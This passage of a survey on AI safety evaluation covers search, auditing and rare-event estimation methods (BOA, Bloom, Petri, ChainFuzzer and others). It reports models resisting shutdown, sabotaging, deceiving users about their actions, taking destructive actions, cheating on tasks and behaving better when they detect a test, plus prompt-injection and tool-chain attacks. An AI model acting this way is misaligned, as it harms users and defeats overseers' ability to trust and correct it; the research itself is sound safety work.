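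It is also unclear what the scores measure. The formula weights each run by its probability, but the experiment's description defines the score as the fraction of explored runs that the judge labels safe. By that second definition, a search that found all three of the backup agent's runs would score 0.33, although 96% of real runs are safe. Like the collision rate from adaptive stress testing, an unweighted fraction partly measures how good the search is at finding failures.

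The table shows the average cost per prompt.

| Model | Tokens generated | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 92,900 | 358 seconds |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6,700 | 122 seconds |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12,800 | 139 seconds |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,100 | 190 seconds |

For most of the models, this is about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs. The smallest model used far more because it often made invalid tool calls and retried. The largest model's figure of 1,100 tokens is suspiciously low. Five continuations of 100 tokens use 500 tokens per chunk, so 1,100 tokens is enough for about two chunks. Unless most continuations ended early, BOA explored very little of that model's tree.

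BOA can also compare defences. Seven test cases used *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hid instructions in a tool result. A system prompt that told the agent not to trust such instructions raised the score of Llama-3.1 8B from 0.40 to 0.83 and that of Qwen2.5 14B from 0.42 to 0.93. A more general safety reminder helped the Qwen model almost as much but lowered the Llama model's score to 0.33. With seven cases, one or two unusual ones could account for that drop.

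### Does an exhausted budget certify safety?

Lin, Suri and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, BOA can certify that no unsafe run has a probability above the threshold. A complete search would prove this, but many unlikely failures can still add up to a large risk, as in adaptive stress testing. Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10⁻⁷ and a million different unsafe runs have a probability of 10⁻⁷ each. Together they make up 10% of the agent's runs. The safety score leaves them out of both its numerator and its denominator because each is below the threshold, so the score can still be 1.

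Language models spread their probability this thinly. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of it a search leaves unexplored. The tool always extends the most likely unfinished text and keeps three totals: the probability of finished texts that satisfy a property, of finished texts that violate it, and of everything still unresolved. The true probability of satisfying the property lies between the first total and the sum of the first and third. These bounds hold no matter when the search stops.

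In one test of BEAVER, five open models were asked to continue toxic sentences under system prompts that encouraged toxic language. Answers had at most 32 tokens, and the goal was for BEAVER to resolve every text with a probability above 0.001. It did so on all but 9 of 1,500 prompts. Even so, an average of 22% to 39% of the probability remained unresolved, depending on the model. Only about 2 percentage points came from shortcuts that discard unlikely tokens, and the rest was in texts that were each too unlikely to check. For Gemma 3 12B, the average probability of a non-toxic answer could be anywhere from 3% to 32%.

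This makes it much harder to prove that a model is safe than that it is unsafe. In another test, the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking decided to refuse in 301 of its recorded chains of thought. BEAVER could certify only one of the answers that followed as at least 90% likely to be non-toxic. The model can word a refusal in so many ways that the probability of each wording falls below the threshold. An agent's run is much longer than 32 tokens, so a search of its tree would probably leave even more unresolved.

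A search can still prove a lower bound on the probability of harm. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) push a model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers to find branches likely to lead to harmful text. They then add up the probabilities that the unmodified model assigns to the harmful texts they find. This total can never exceed the true probability of harm, even if the activation changes guide the search poorly.

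BOA could report a similar range by tracking the probability it has not explored. If it had found safe runs with a total probability of 70% and unsafe runs with a total probability of 1%, the agent's true chance of a safe run would be between 70% and 99%. The safety score for the same search would be 0.70 / 0.71, or 0.986, because it leaves out the unexplored 29%.

In practice, BOA doesn't search the whole tree above the threshold either. In the single-turn tests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.33 permitted tokens per step, which gives about 29 possible chunks of four tokens. The agent version tries at most ten chunks, then continues from only a sample of the completed turns. The paper doesn't state which ε the agent experiment used, so readers can't tell how unlikely the excluded runs were.

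BOA also treats the result of a tool call as fixed, so only the model's choices create branches. If no colleague edits files in the test environment, BOA could search every possible output of the original backup agent and still give it a score of 1.

BOA also counts a run as safe if it contains an invalid tool call, because the call never takes effect. In real use, the agent would typically see an error message, correct the call and perhaps do the damage on its second attempt. Lin, Suri and colleagues acknowledge that this rule can raise the scores of weaker models. Llama-3.1 8B probably benefited the most and still had the lowest score, so they conclude that the real gap between the models is, if anything, larger.

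### DIVERT: branching on what the user says

A search can also vary the environment and leave the agent unchanged. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) does this for customer service agents, with a language model playing the customer. Before each customer message, its method, DIVERT, saves a *snapshot* that includes the conversation, the agent's memory, the customer's state and the database behind the tools.

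After a complete run, a language model picks the customer message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour the most. It writes three alternatives that pursue the same goal, and DIVERT picks the one least similar to the original. DIVERT then restores the snapshot and continues with the new message. In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight but has no proof of insurance, and the agent correctly refuses. In the new branch, the customer supplies an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancels the flight even though the airline's records show no insurance.

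The main tests used τ-bench, a benchmark with airline, retail and telecom tasks. GPT-OSS-120B played both the agent and the customer. Every method had 12 runs per task. The table shows averages over the three areas.

| Method | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 complete runs | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 complete runs, 4 branches from a chosen point | 15.1 | 75 |
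| The same, with a new customer message | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, with the least similar of three messages | 16.2 | 81 |

The second row shows that failures per token can be a misleading measure. Branches use fewer tokens than complete runs because they skip the beginning, so failures per token rose even though the method found failures in fewer tasks. Only the new messages increased the number of tasks in which failures were found, and the increase was small, from 78 to 81. The comparison is a little more favourable when token use is roughly equal. On the airline tasks, six complete runs per task used about 1.1 million tokens and found failures in 40 tasks, while two complete runs and four branches used 1.0 million and found failures in 43.

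These failures are common. A complete airline run takes about 4,100 agent tokens, so 100,000 tokens are enough for about 25 runs, and around 15 of those failed. The benchmark also counts any task the agent doesn't complete correctly as a failure, whether or not the agent broke a rule. DIVERT therefore found common failures with fewer tokens, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

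The simulated customer may have caused some of the failures. Nakash and colleagues had a language model check the airline conversations, and it judged that 28% of the original customer messages did not pursue the task's goal. The figure for the new messages was 25%, so DIVERT neither caused nor solved the problem.

DIVERT chooses messages because they are different, without estimating how often real customers would send them, so it can't give a failure rate, even one limited to likely runs as BOA's score is. It still covers some of the risk that BOA leaves out, since a surprising customer message is an event in the environment. Nakash and colleagues suggest varying tool results and other events in the same way. For the backup agent, these events could include a colleague's edit.

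### What a snapshot has to include

Branching is only valid if every branch starts from the same state. In software projects, that state includes files, installed packages and running services, all of which an agent can change. *SPROUT* (2026), which presents a training method for coding agents, notes that most earlier methods branch only the conversation. If one branch of a backup test deletes a file, the next branch may find it missing, even though its own conversation contains no deletion.

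*Planarian* (2026) creates the opposite mismatch by restoring an agent's local files and remote services together while leaving the conversation unchanged, so that the agent remembers its failed attempts. This helps an agent finish a job. In a failure search, it would produce runs that could never happen in normal use, because the agent would remember events that the environment has undone.

Even accurate snapshots don't guarantee a better search. *Returning to Development States* (2026) set out to show that coding agents solve more tasks by branching from promising snapshots than by starting again with the same number of tokens, but branching solved fewer. It split the tokens among too many attempts and often continued from states that only looked promising. Full snapshots did help when progress was stored outside the project's source code. In a task that kept its progress in a database,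 agents succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts from a full snapshot and in none of 5 when only the source code was restored. The study looked for solutions, but a search for failures also has to choose which states should get more tokens.

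## Language models that search for failures in other models and agents

DIVERT uses a language model to write the customer's messages but takes its tasks from a benchmark. In *automated auditing*, a language model called the *auditor* invents the whole situation. It reads a description of a behaviour, makes up scenarios in which the behaviour might occur, and then plays the user and the tools in a conversation with the *target*, the model under test. A judge, usually another language model, scores the transcript. The tester doesn't need a formula for the property or access to the target's internals, so the method works on the largest models.

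### Bloom: measuring one behaviour

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present an open-source tool from Anthropic that runs this loop in four stages. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent deletes files that have no current backup:

1. **Understanding.** The auditor reads the description and any example transcripts, then writes down what counts as the behaviour and how it might come about.
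2. **Ideation.** It invents scenarios, such as a law firm clearing out old contracts or a photo studio that is running out of disk space.
3. **Rollout.** It acts out each scenario with the target. No real drive exists, so if the target asks when a file last changed, the auditor makes up a date. The conversation ends when the target shows the behaviour or reaches a turn limit.
4. **Judgement.** The judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

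The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. The auditor picks scenarios likely to provoke the behaviour, so this rate isn't a failure probability, and neither is the collision rate from adaptive stress testing. Comparisons between models are more informative.

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage when instructed to, resisting shutdown, and favouring their own work when asked to judge impartially. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, 19,200 in total. The four tests took only a few days to design and generate. In a separate check on self-favouring, Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order as an earlier test by Anthropic.

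They also tried Bloom on models with known faults. They gave ten copies of Claude secret instructions to adopt an odd habit, such as flattering the user or becoming more cheerful as the conversation went on. Bloom could tell nine of the ten from an ordinary Claude model. The tenth habit was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. The instructions presumably made these habits common, so the experiment doesn't show that Bloom can find a rare one.

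The results depend heavily on the auditor. The cheerful copy scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, but about 6 points higher with the other auditors. Giving the auditor more time to reason also changed how the targets ranked on self-favouring. A low score can therefore mean either that the target behaves well or that the auditor is bad at provoking the behaviour being tested.

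### Petri: exploring many behaviours

Bloom measures a behaviour specified in advance, while Petri, which Anthropic released two months earlier, is meant to find behaviours that nobody has singled out yet. The tester writes *seed instructions*, a short description of a situation to explore, and the auditor improvises from there. Anthropic says the auditor can send messages, create tools, make up their results and roll the conversation back to an earlier point to try something else. Rolling back is a form of the branching described in the previous section, but there are no real files or servers to restore. The auditor can still contradict itself, for instance by listing a file it has already reported as deleted.

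For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 seeds against every target, and three judges scored the resulting 362 conversations per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, usually by doing something nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting it when questioned. All of these models now have successors. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores mean little, because they depend on how many of the seeds give the target a chance to misbehave.

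In May 2026, Anthropic released Petri 3.0, which incorporates Bloom, and handed the project to the nonprofit Meridian Labs to keep it independent of any AI developer. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Claude Mythos 5 was released in June 2026. In behavioural tests, Anthropic found the model roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and better aligned than other developers' models, but it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal.

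### Learning from earlier conversations

Bloom's auditor reacts to the target within a conversation but does not use the results of earlier conversations. BLOOM-WILT, an extension of Bloom, adds feedback in two places. First, it runs each scenario several times. Before each new attempt, it gives the auditor some of the earlier transcripts with their scores, and the auditor writes a new strategy and opening message. The judge's score guides this search in place of robustness.

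The other change affects how the target picks its words. For each token, BLOOM-WILT calculates the model's ordinary probabilities and the probabilities it would have if it had instructions to show the behaviour. It then favours tokens that are likely in both cases. Here is an invented example with three possible tokens:

| Token | Ordinary probability | Probability with instructions | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
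| A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.00001 | 0.30 | 0.000003 |

If the program multiplied the two probabilities and rescaled the products, it would choose B 69% of the time instead of 15%. It would almost never choose C, which the target would hardly ever write by itself. BLOOM-WILT also excludes any token whose ordinary probability is below a set minimum.

The test compared BLOOM-WILT with plain Bloom on eight behaviours in four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One behaviour, bringing up goblins in an unrelated conversation, was a harmless control. With the same amount of computing, BLOOM-WILT scored higher in 30 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model. The two methods also ranked the models differently on safety, so a ranking from a weak search can be misleading.

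The next table shows one harmful behaviour in one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B. The scores are averages over 100 scenarios, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Judge's score | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, one conversation per scenario | 23.5% | 50.4% |
| Bloom, best of several conversations | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| New strategies only | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| Favouring likely tokens only | 99.5% | 54.4% |
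| Both (BLOOM-WILT) | 100% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of tokens. The last column suggests that the failures are as natural for the model as its ordinary answers, but an average can stay high even if one decisive choice was unlikely. Suppose a 100-token answer starts with a word that the model would choose 1 time in 100, and every other token has a probability of 0.56. The average is still about 0.55. Three such choices would have a combined probability of one in a million. BLOOM-WILT can therefore produce examples of what a model might plausibly write, which developers can use for training, but it can't estimate how often the model fails. It also needs the target's token probabilities. Tests on such small models are weak evidence about the largest ones.

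### Rewarding variety

A search that counts only failures tends to repeat the first kind it finds, as adaptive stress testing did at the crosswalk. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, therefore define the value of a search so that it rewards variety. If the search finds K kinds of failure, with n₁ examples of the first kind, n₂ of the second and so on, its value is

min(n₁, m) + min(n₂, m) + … + min(n_K, m)

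where m is the largest number of examples that count for any one kind. With m = 5, finding 40 examples of one kind is worth 5 points. Finding only ten failures of four kinds, with 3, 3, 2 and 2 examples, is worth 10.

ProbeLLM sorts failures into kinds only after the search, so it can't maximise this value directly. It grows two trees of test questions. In the *macro* tree, a language model writes questions on topics unlike those already covered. In the *micro* tree, the model makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing a name, to see whether similar questions also cause errors. ProbeLLM chooses which tree and which question to extend using nearly the same rule as the tree search for aircraft near-collisions, but replaces the average reward with the share of a question's follow-ups that the target got wrong.

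The experiments covered 12 models and took their first questions from five benchmarks. The share of tests that explored new topics varied a lot. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 76% when the search started from one benchmark and 45% when it started from another.

After the search, ProbeLLM groups the failures by both the question and the error, so two questions on the same topic can end up in different groups. A language model then describes each group using typical failures and similar questions that the target answered correctly, which help keep the description from being too broad.

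ProbeLLM uses only questions whose answers it can check, for example by searching the web or running code. This makes the failures it finds more reliable than those based on a judge's opinion, but it excludes most of the behaviours that Bloom and Petri test.

### Testing whether a failure recurs

An agent may fail because of a general weakness or because of something peculiar to the task. To tell these apart, *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to explain each failure and then build *sibling tasks*, which keep the suspected cause but change the setting. These tasks run in real software environments, unlike Bloom's scenarios.

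Suppose the explanation for the backup agent's failure is that it trusts its notes after somebody has edited the file. In a sibling task, the agent might have to remove old database records, one of which a colleague updates after the agent has backed it up. The agent would fail again because the task includes the edit. If the explanation were that the agent mishandles spreadsheets, the sibling tasks would contain spreadsheets but probably no such edit, and the agent would pass.

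ProbeAgent classifies an error as agent behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the sibling tasks, with a minimum of three tasks. It tested 119 explanations:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in at least two-thirds of sibling tasks | 20 |
| Error recurred in fewer | 26 |
| Error recurred in none | 48 |
| Fewer than three sibling tasks tested | 25 |

About half of the 94 explanations with enough sibling tasks predicted no new failures. Some may still be right. The search ran each task three times, so three siblings give nine runs. If an error occurs in only 10% of runs when its cause is present, there is a 39% chance that it won't appear in any of the nine.

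Building valid tasks was also hard. ProbeAgent made 1,451 attempts and automatically rejected 349 of them, for instance because the reference solution failed or an agent could pass by doing nothing. A second language model agent reviewed the rest and rejected another 638, which a search relying on the automatic checks alone would have used. The most common problem it found, in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work.

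In the full study, Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of models and agent software, and described 536 distinct errors. In one, the agent kept planning an action but never carried it out. Many of the errors were failures to finish the job, which often break no safety rule.

### What counts as a different failure?

The number of distinct failures depends partly on how finely the tester divides them. ProbeAgent's usual method sorted 961 of the failures into 505 groups. Without a rule that splits loosely connected groups, it produced 23, one of which contained 650 failures. The finer division was more accurate. When new failures were sorted using the group descriptions, a language model judge agreed with 92% of the choices for the finer division and 78% for the coarser one. But there is no natural point at which to stop dividing, so counts from different studies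 are not comparable. They also don't indicate how many kinds of failure remain to be found.

Bloom instead measures the diversity of its scenarios, which the tester can set in advance. At a setting of 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten scenarios in five versions each. Scenarios that nearly always provoked the behaviour, or almost never did, gave similar results in all their versions. Fifty such tests therefore provide much less evidence than 50 separate scenarios would.

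### Fuzzing chains of tools

Some failures arise only when an agent combines tools. For example, one tool downloads a file from the web, another saves it and a third runs it. Each step can be reasonable, but together they let a stranger's code run on the user's computer. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, look for such chains with *grey-box fuzzing*, which analyses the source code of the tools but only observes how the language model uses them. It works backwards from the danger:

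1. ChainFuzzer searches the code for sensitive operations, such as running a command or querying a database, and keeps those that a tool's inputs can influence.
2. It looks for other tools that could supply those inputs, either directly or through a shared file or database. A language model discards chains that no realistic task would need.
3. A language model writes a request that should lead the agent through the chain. ChainFuzzer runs it, compares the actual tool calls with the intended ones and corrects the request where they differ. It accepts a request that works five times in a row.
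4. It introduces untrusted data and checks whether the data affect the sensitive operation.

The backup agent's notes are a similar indirect connection, since one step writes them and a later step relies on them.

Working backwards makes the search much smaller. The 20 open-source agent applications in the study had about 50 tools each, which gives about 125,000 possible sequences of just three calls. ChainFuzzer kept an average of 119 chains per application. In a manual check of 200 chains, every link was correct in 183. The check did not measure how many chains ChainFuzzer missed.

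ChainFuzzer found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Testing one tool at a time would have missed 302 of them, because they required more than one tool. In 140 cases, the untrusted data came from outside content such as a web page, so an attack would not need a malicious user. The search took 68 hours and used about 121 million tokens.

Like Girma's search programs for robots, ChainFuzzer depended on feedback from running the system. On a sample of 200 chains, the first version of the request led the agent through the whole chain in 27% of runs, and the corrected version did so in 95%. But like other guided searches, ChainFuzzer doesn't show how often the failures would occur in ordinary use.

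### Contrived scenarios

The auditor invents the emails, files and colleagues in its scenarios, and critics object that behaviour in such scenarios may not carry over to real use. One measure of this problem is the *realism win rate*, which is how often a model mistakes an audit transcript for the real one when shown both. If the two were indistinguishable, the rate would be 50%.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports that coding audits run with Petri were picked as more realistic only 4.6% of the time. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised this to 32.8%. The audits tested whether the target would cheat on its task, and the rate of cheating did not change significantly. This is some evidence that unrealistic details had not distorted the earlier results, at least for that behaviour.

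*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) improves the auditor's messages before the target receives them. A copy of the target criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks the most realistic version. This roughly tripled the realism win rate for three of the four targets.

The same paper introduces Dish, which is available as an add-on for Petri through Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*. Dish runs the target inside real coding software such as Claude Code, with that software's own system prompt and tools, while the auditor controls the user's messages and the tool results. Combining both methods gave the most realistic audits for every target, but the win rate stayed below 50%.

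When the researchers used a similar amount of computing for longer audits with more branches, they found more concerning behaviour, but the conversations were less realistic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead starts from transcripts of real coding sessions, so the auditor doesn't have to invent the beginning.

### Targets that recognise a test

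A target may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave better than it would in normal use. Some clues come from the scenario, such as unusual access to secrets. Others come from clumsy simulation, such as a user who behaves implausibly. Removing the first kind would often remove the temptation that the test depends on, so Anthropic concentrated on the second for Petri 2.0. A filter checks the auditor's messages and triggers a rewrite if they seem unrealistic. The filter and better seeds together produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models stated that they were in a test.

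As a side effect, the change made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some targets missed them. Their scores for taking drastic action without being asked fell, but this doesn't show that they would have held back if they had noticed the opportunities.

Counting explicit statements also misses cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced one of its choices. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

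A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. One added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

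According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with extra safeguards against misuse. Suppose it cheats 34% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 7% when it does, and that it suspects one in 43% of audits. The audits would then show a cheating rate of

0.57 · 34% + 0.43 · 7% ≈ 22%

which is about a third too low. This combines results from different tasks, so it only illustrates how large the error could be. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and a model that reads that it is in a test may react differently from one that works it out.

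Tests can also overstate concerning behaviour, because a model that believes nothing is real may take fewer precautions. In the experiments with critiques from a copy of the target, the more realistic audits found slightly more concerning behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, but slightly less in GPT-5.5. Testers therefore can't apply the same correction to every model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

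### Failures the auditor does not think of

An auditor could find the backup agent's flaw in a single conversation if it generated the badly timed edit, but the agent could pass thousands of audits that don't include such an edit. A bounded model checker always covers the edit once it is in the environment model, but nobody has a complete list of what can happen in an office.

Auditor models also differ in the test questions they write. When Gupta and colleagues had language models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Using several auditors, as Petri's developers do, helps only where the auditors miss different failures.

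People can supply some of the missing ideas. The current version of Petri has more than 170 built-in seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, and its developers have asked users to contribute more. They recommend drawing on real incidents because these can reveal combinations of events that nobody would have invented.

Developers can also test the whole auditing process on a model with a fault they planted. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to openly sabotage the company. Such a model is much easier to catch than one with a rare flaw like the backup agent's.

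## Estimating the rate of rare failures in language models

The elicitation rate of an audit depends on the scenarios that the auditor invents, so it doesn't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. A failure rate needs a reference distribution, which for a language model has two parts: how often each input occurs and how likely the model is to give each possible answer. If D(x) is the probability of input x, and r(x) is the chance that the model fails on it, the overall failure rate is

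P = Σ D(x) · r(x)

Either factor can make a failure rare. The original backup agent fails whenever a colleague edits a file between backup and deletion, but only 1 job in 10,000 contains such an edit. Another agent might skip the backup in 1 job out of 10,000, whatever the job, because it occasionally picks an unlikely word. Both agents have the same P, but different tests expose them:

| Test | Agent with a rare input | Agent with a rare output |
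|---|---|---|
| One ordinary job, repeated 30,000 times | finds nothing | 95% chance of a failure |
| 30,000 different jobs, once each | 95% chance of a failure | 95% chance of a failure |
| The same 30,000 jobs with greedy decoding | 95% chance of a failure | finds nothing |

### Rare answers to a fixed request

A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on a later attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) hold the request fixed and measure r(x). They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times with random sampling. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

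| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples per request, even a low error rate in the judge matters. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to produce a harmful answer even if the model always refused. The judge is probably more accurate than that, since it flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, but some of the answers it flagged from the other models may still be harmless.

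Angell and colleagues avoid drawing 10,000 answers per request by using importance sampling, with a less safe version of the target model as the proposal distribution. Unlike BOA's safety score, their estimate also covers answers that are individually very unlikely. It matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

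They also tried the method on harmless but leading questions that might prompt a model to flatter the user or make up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest when bad answers were rarest.

The brute-force estimates are too imprecise to check the lowest rates. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimated rate of 1 in 1,000, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. The comparison by Angell and colleagues also excludes every request for which brute force found no harmful answer. Estimates far below 1 in 10,000 therefore depend on the assumption that the less safe version produces the same kinds of harmful answer as the target.

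Rewording a request can change the rate by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 versions of 309 of the requests, with no attempt to trick the target. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated rate of about 1 in 8 million. One rewording, which asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances, raised it to 28%. The same request went from about 1 in 1 million to 19% on Phi-4, and from 1 in 5,000 to 45% on Qwen2.5-7B. These are the worst of 25 versions, so a typical rewording changes the rate less. Still, the rate for one wording is not a reliable estimate of the rate when another user words the same request differently.

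### Rare inputs in small models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next token. Their models use greedy decoding, so each input has exactly one output, and a token is rare only if the inputs that produce it are rare.

They used three tiny transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to get reference probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under ordinary sampling.

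Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling that favour input tokens likely to trigger the target. They have to find at least one input that triggers it, which can be impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers.

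They therefore also tried to estimate the probability without finding such an input. Their main method of this kind, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition*, records the model's internal state just before it chooses a token and splits that state into two parts. It then combines the first part from every run with the second part from every other run. Suppose the target token appears only if both parts are extreme, and each is extreme in 1 run out of 10,000. In 65,000 runs, each part is extreme about 6.5 times, but almost certainly never both in the same run. Recombining the parts gives about 4.3 billion artificial states, and both parts are extreme in about 42 of them, or 1 in 100 million, which is the correct probability if the two parts are independent.

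In the experiments, importance sampling was more accurate than recombination, and both did better than ordinary sampling. However, the comparison depends on how one scores an error. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, so every method's results were first adjusted with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application.

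*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces this penalty with one that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how heavily to penalize underestimates relative to overestimates. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling estimates for the rarest tokens were often zero, because the search had found no input that produced them.

They also propose a form of multilevel splitting that searches over internal states instead of texts. The score at each stage is how close the target token is to being the model's first choice. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate.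 A developer worried about catastrophic failures might accept that bias, but it would produce many false alarms in routine monitoring.

Splitting over internal states draws them from a distribution fitted to real ones, so some of the extreme states it finds may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are diagnostic evidence and not a safety certificate. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion gets only about four hits in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a relative standard error of about 48%.

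Neither study uses realistic text. Their inputs are tokens drawn independently, and a failure is a single token, which a developer could simply filter out.

### Splitting with artificial prompts

Outside testers can't search over the internal states of commercial models because they don't have access to them. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) introduce RARETRAP, which needs only prompts and answers. They applied it to ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

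Splitting makes small changes to an input, but text has no natural small step from one word to the next. RARETRAP therefore starts with 200 random numbers and converts them into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the numerical representations of words in a separate small model. A small change to the numbers changes some of the tokens. The prompts are mostly meaningless strings, but each has a well-defined probability.

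The failures are runaway answers of at least 20,000 tokens and, on the open models, answers that repeat themselves almost entirely. Both waste computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of answers to 1,000 random prompts exceeded 878 tokens. Among prompts that passed that level, a tenth exceeded 1,719 tokens, and among those, a tenth exceeded 8,118. Of the prompts that passed all three levels, 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated rate is

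0.1 · 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. The search used 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one such answer.

GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, gave runaway answers at a rate of 1.3%. In nearly all of them, hidden reasoning used up the whole budget and the user would have seen no text. The gap between the two models is partly due to a safety filter, which blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude. If the blocked prompts had led to runaway answers as often as the rest, Claude's rate would have been about 1 in 800, still a tenth of GPT-5.4's.

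The open models used greedy decoding, so their results measure only rare inputs. The rates for the two commercial models also reflect rare outputs, because those models used random sampling.

These rates hold only for RARETRAP's artificial prompts. When Eshra and colleagues built the prompts from a different small model, the rates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. The open model Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced runaway answers to 54.5% of prompts built from its own word representations but 0.9% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Eshra and colleagues present the results as a way to compare models under a common distribution, not as rates to expect in use. Among the open models, the rate of runaway answers to the Qwen3-0.6B prompts ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

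The splitting itself seems to work. In the four cases where Eshra and colleagues compared it with direct sampling, the average of five splitting runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They caution that these comparisons don't cover failures that are much rarer.

### Forecasting the worst case at deployment scale

A developer who can test 1,000 requests may want to know what will happen over a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the requests that came closest to causing a failure. For each one, they measure r(x), which they call the *elicitation probability*, and convert it into a score:

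ψ = −ln(−ln r)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

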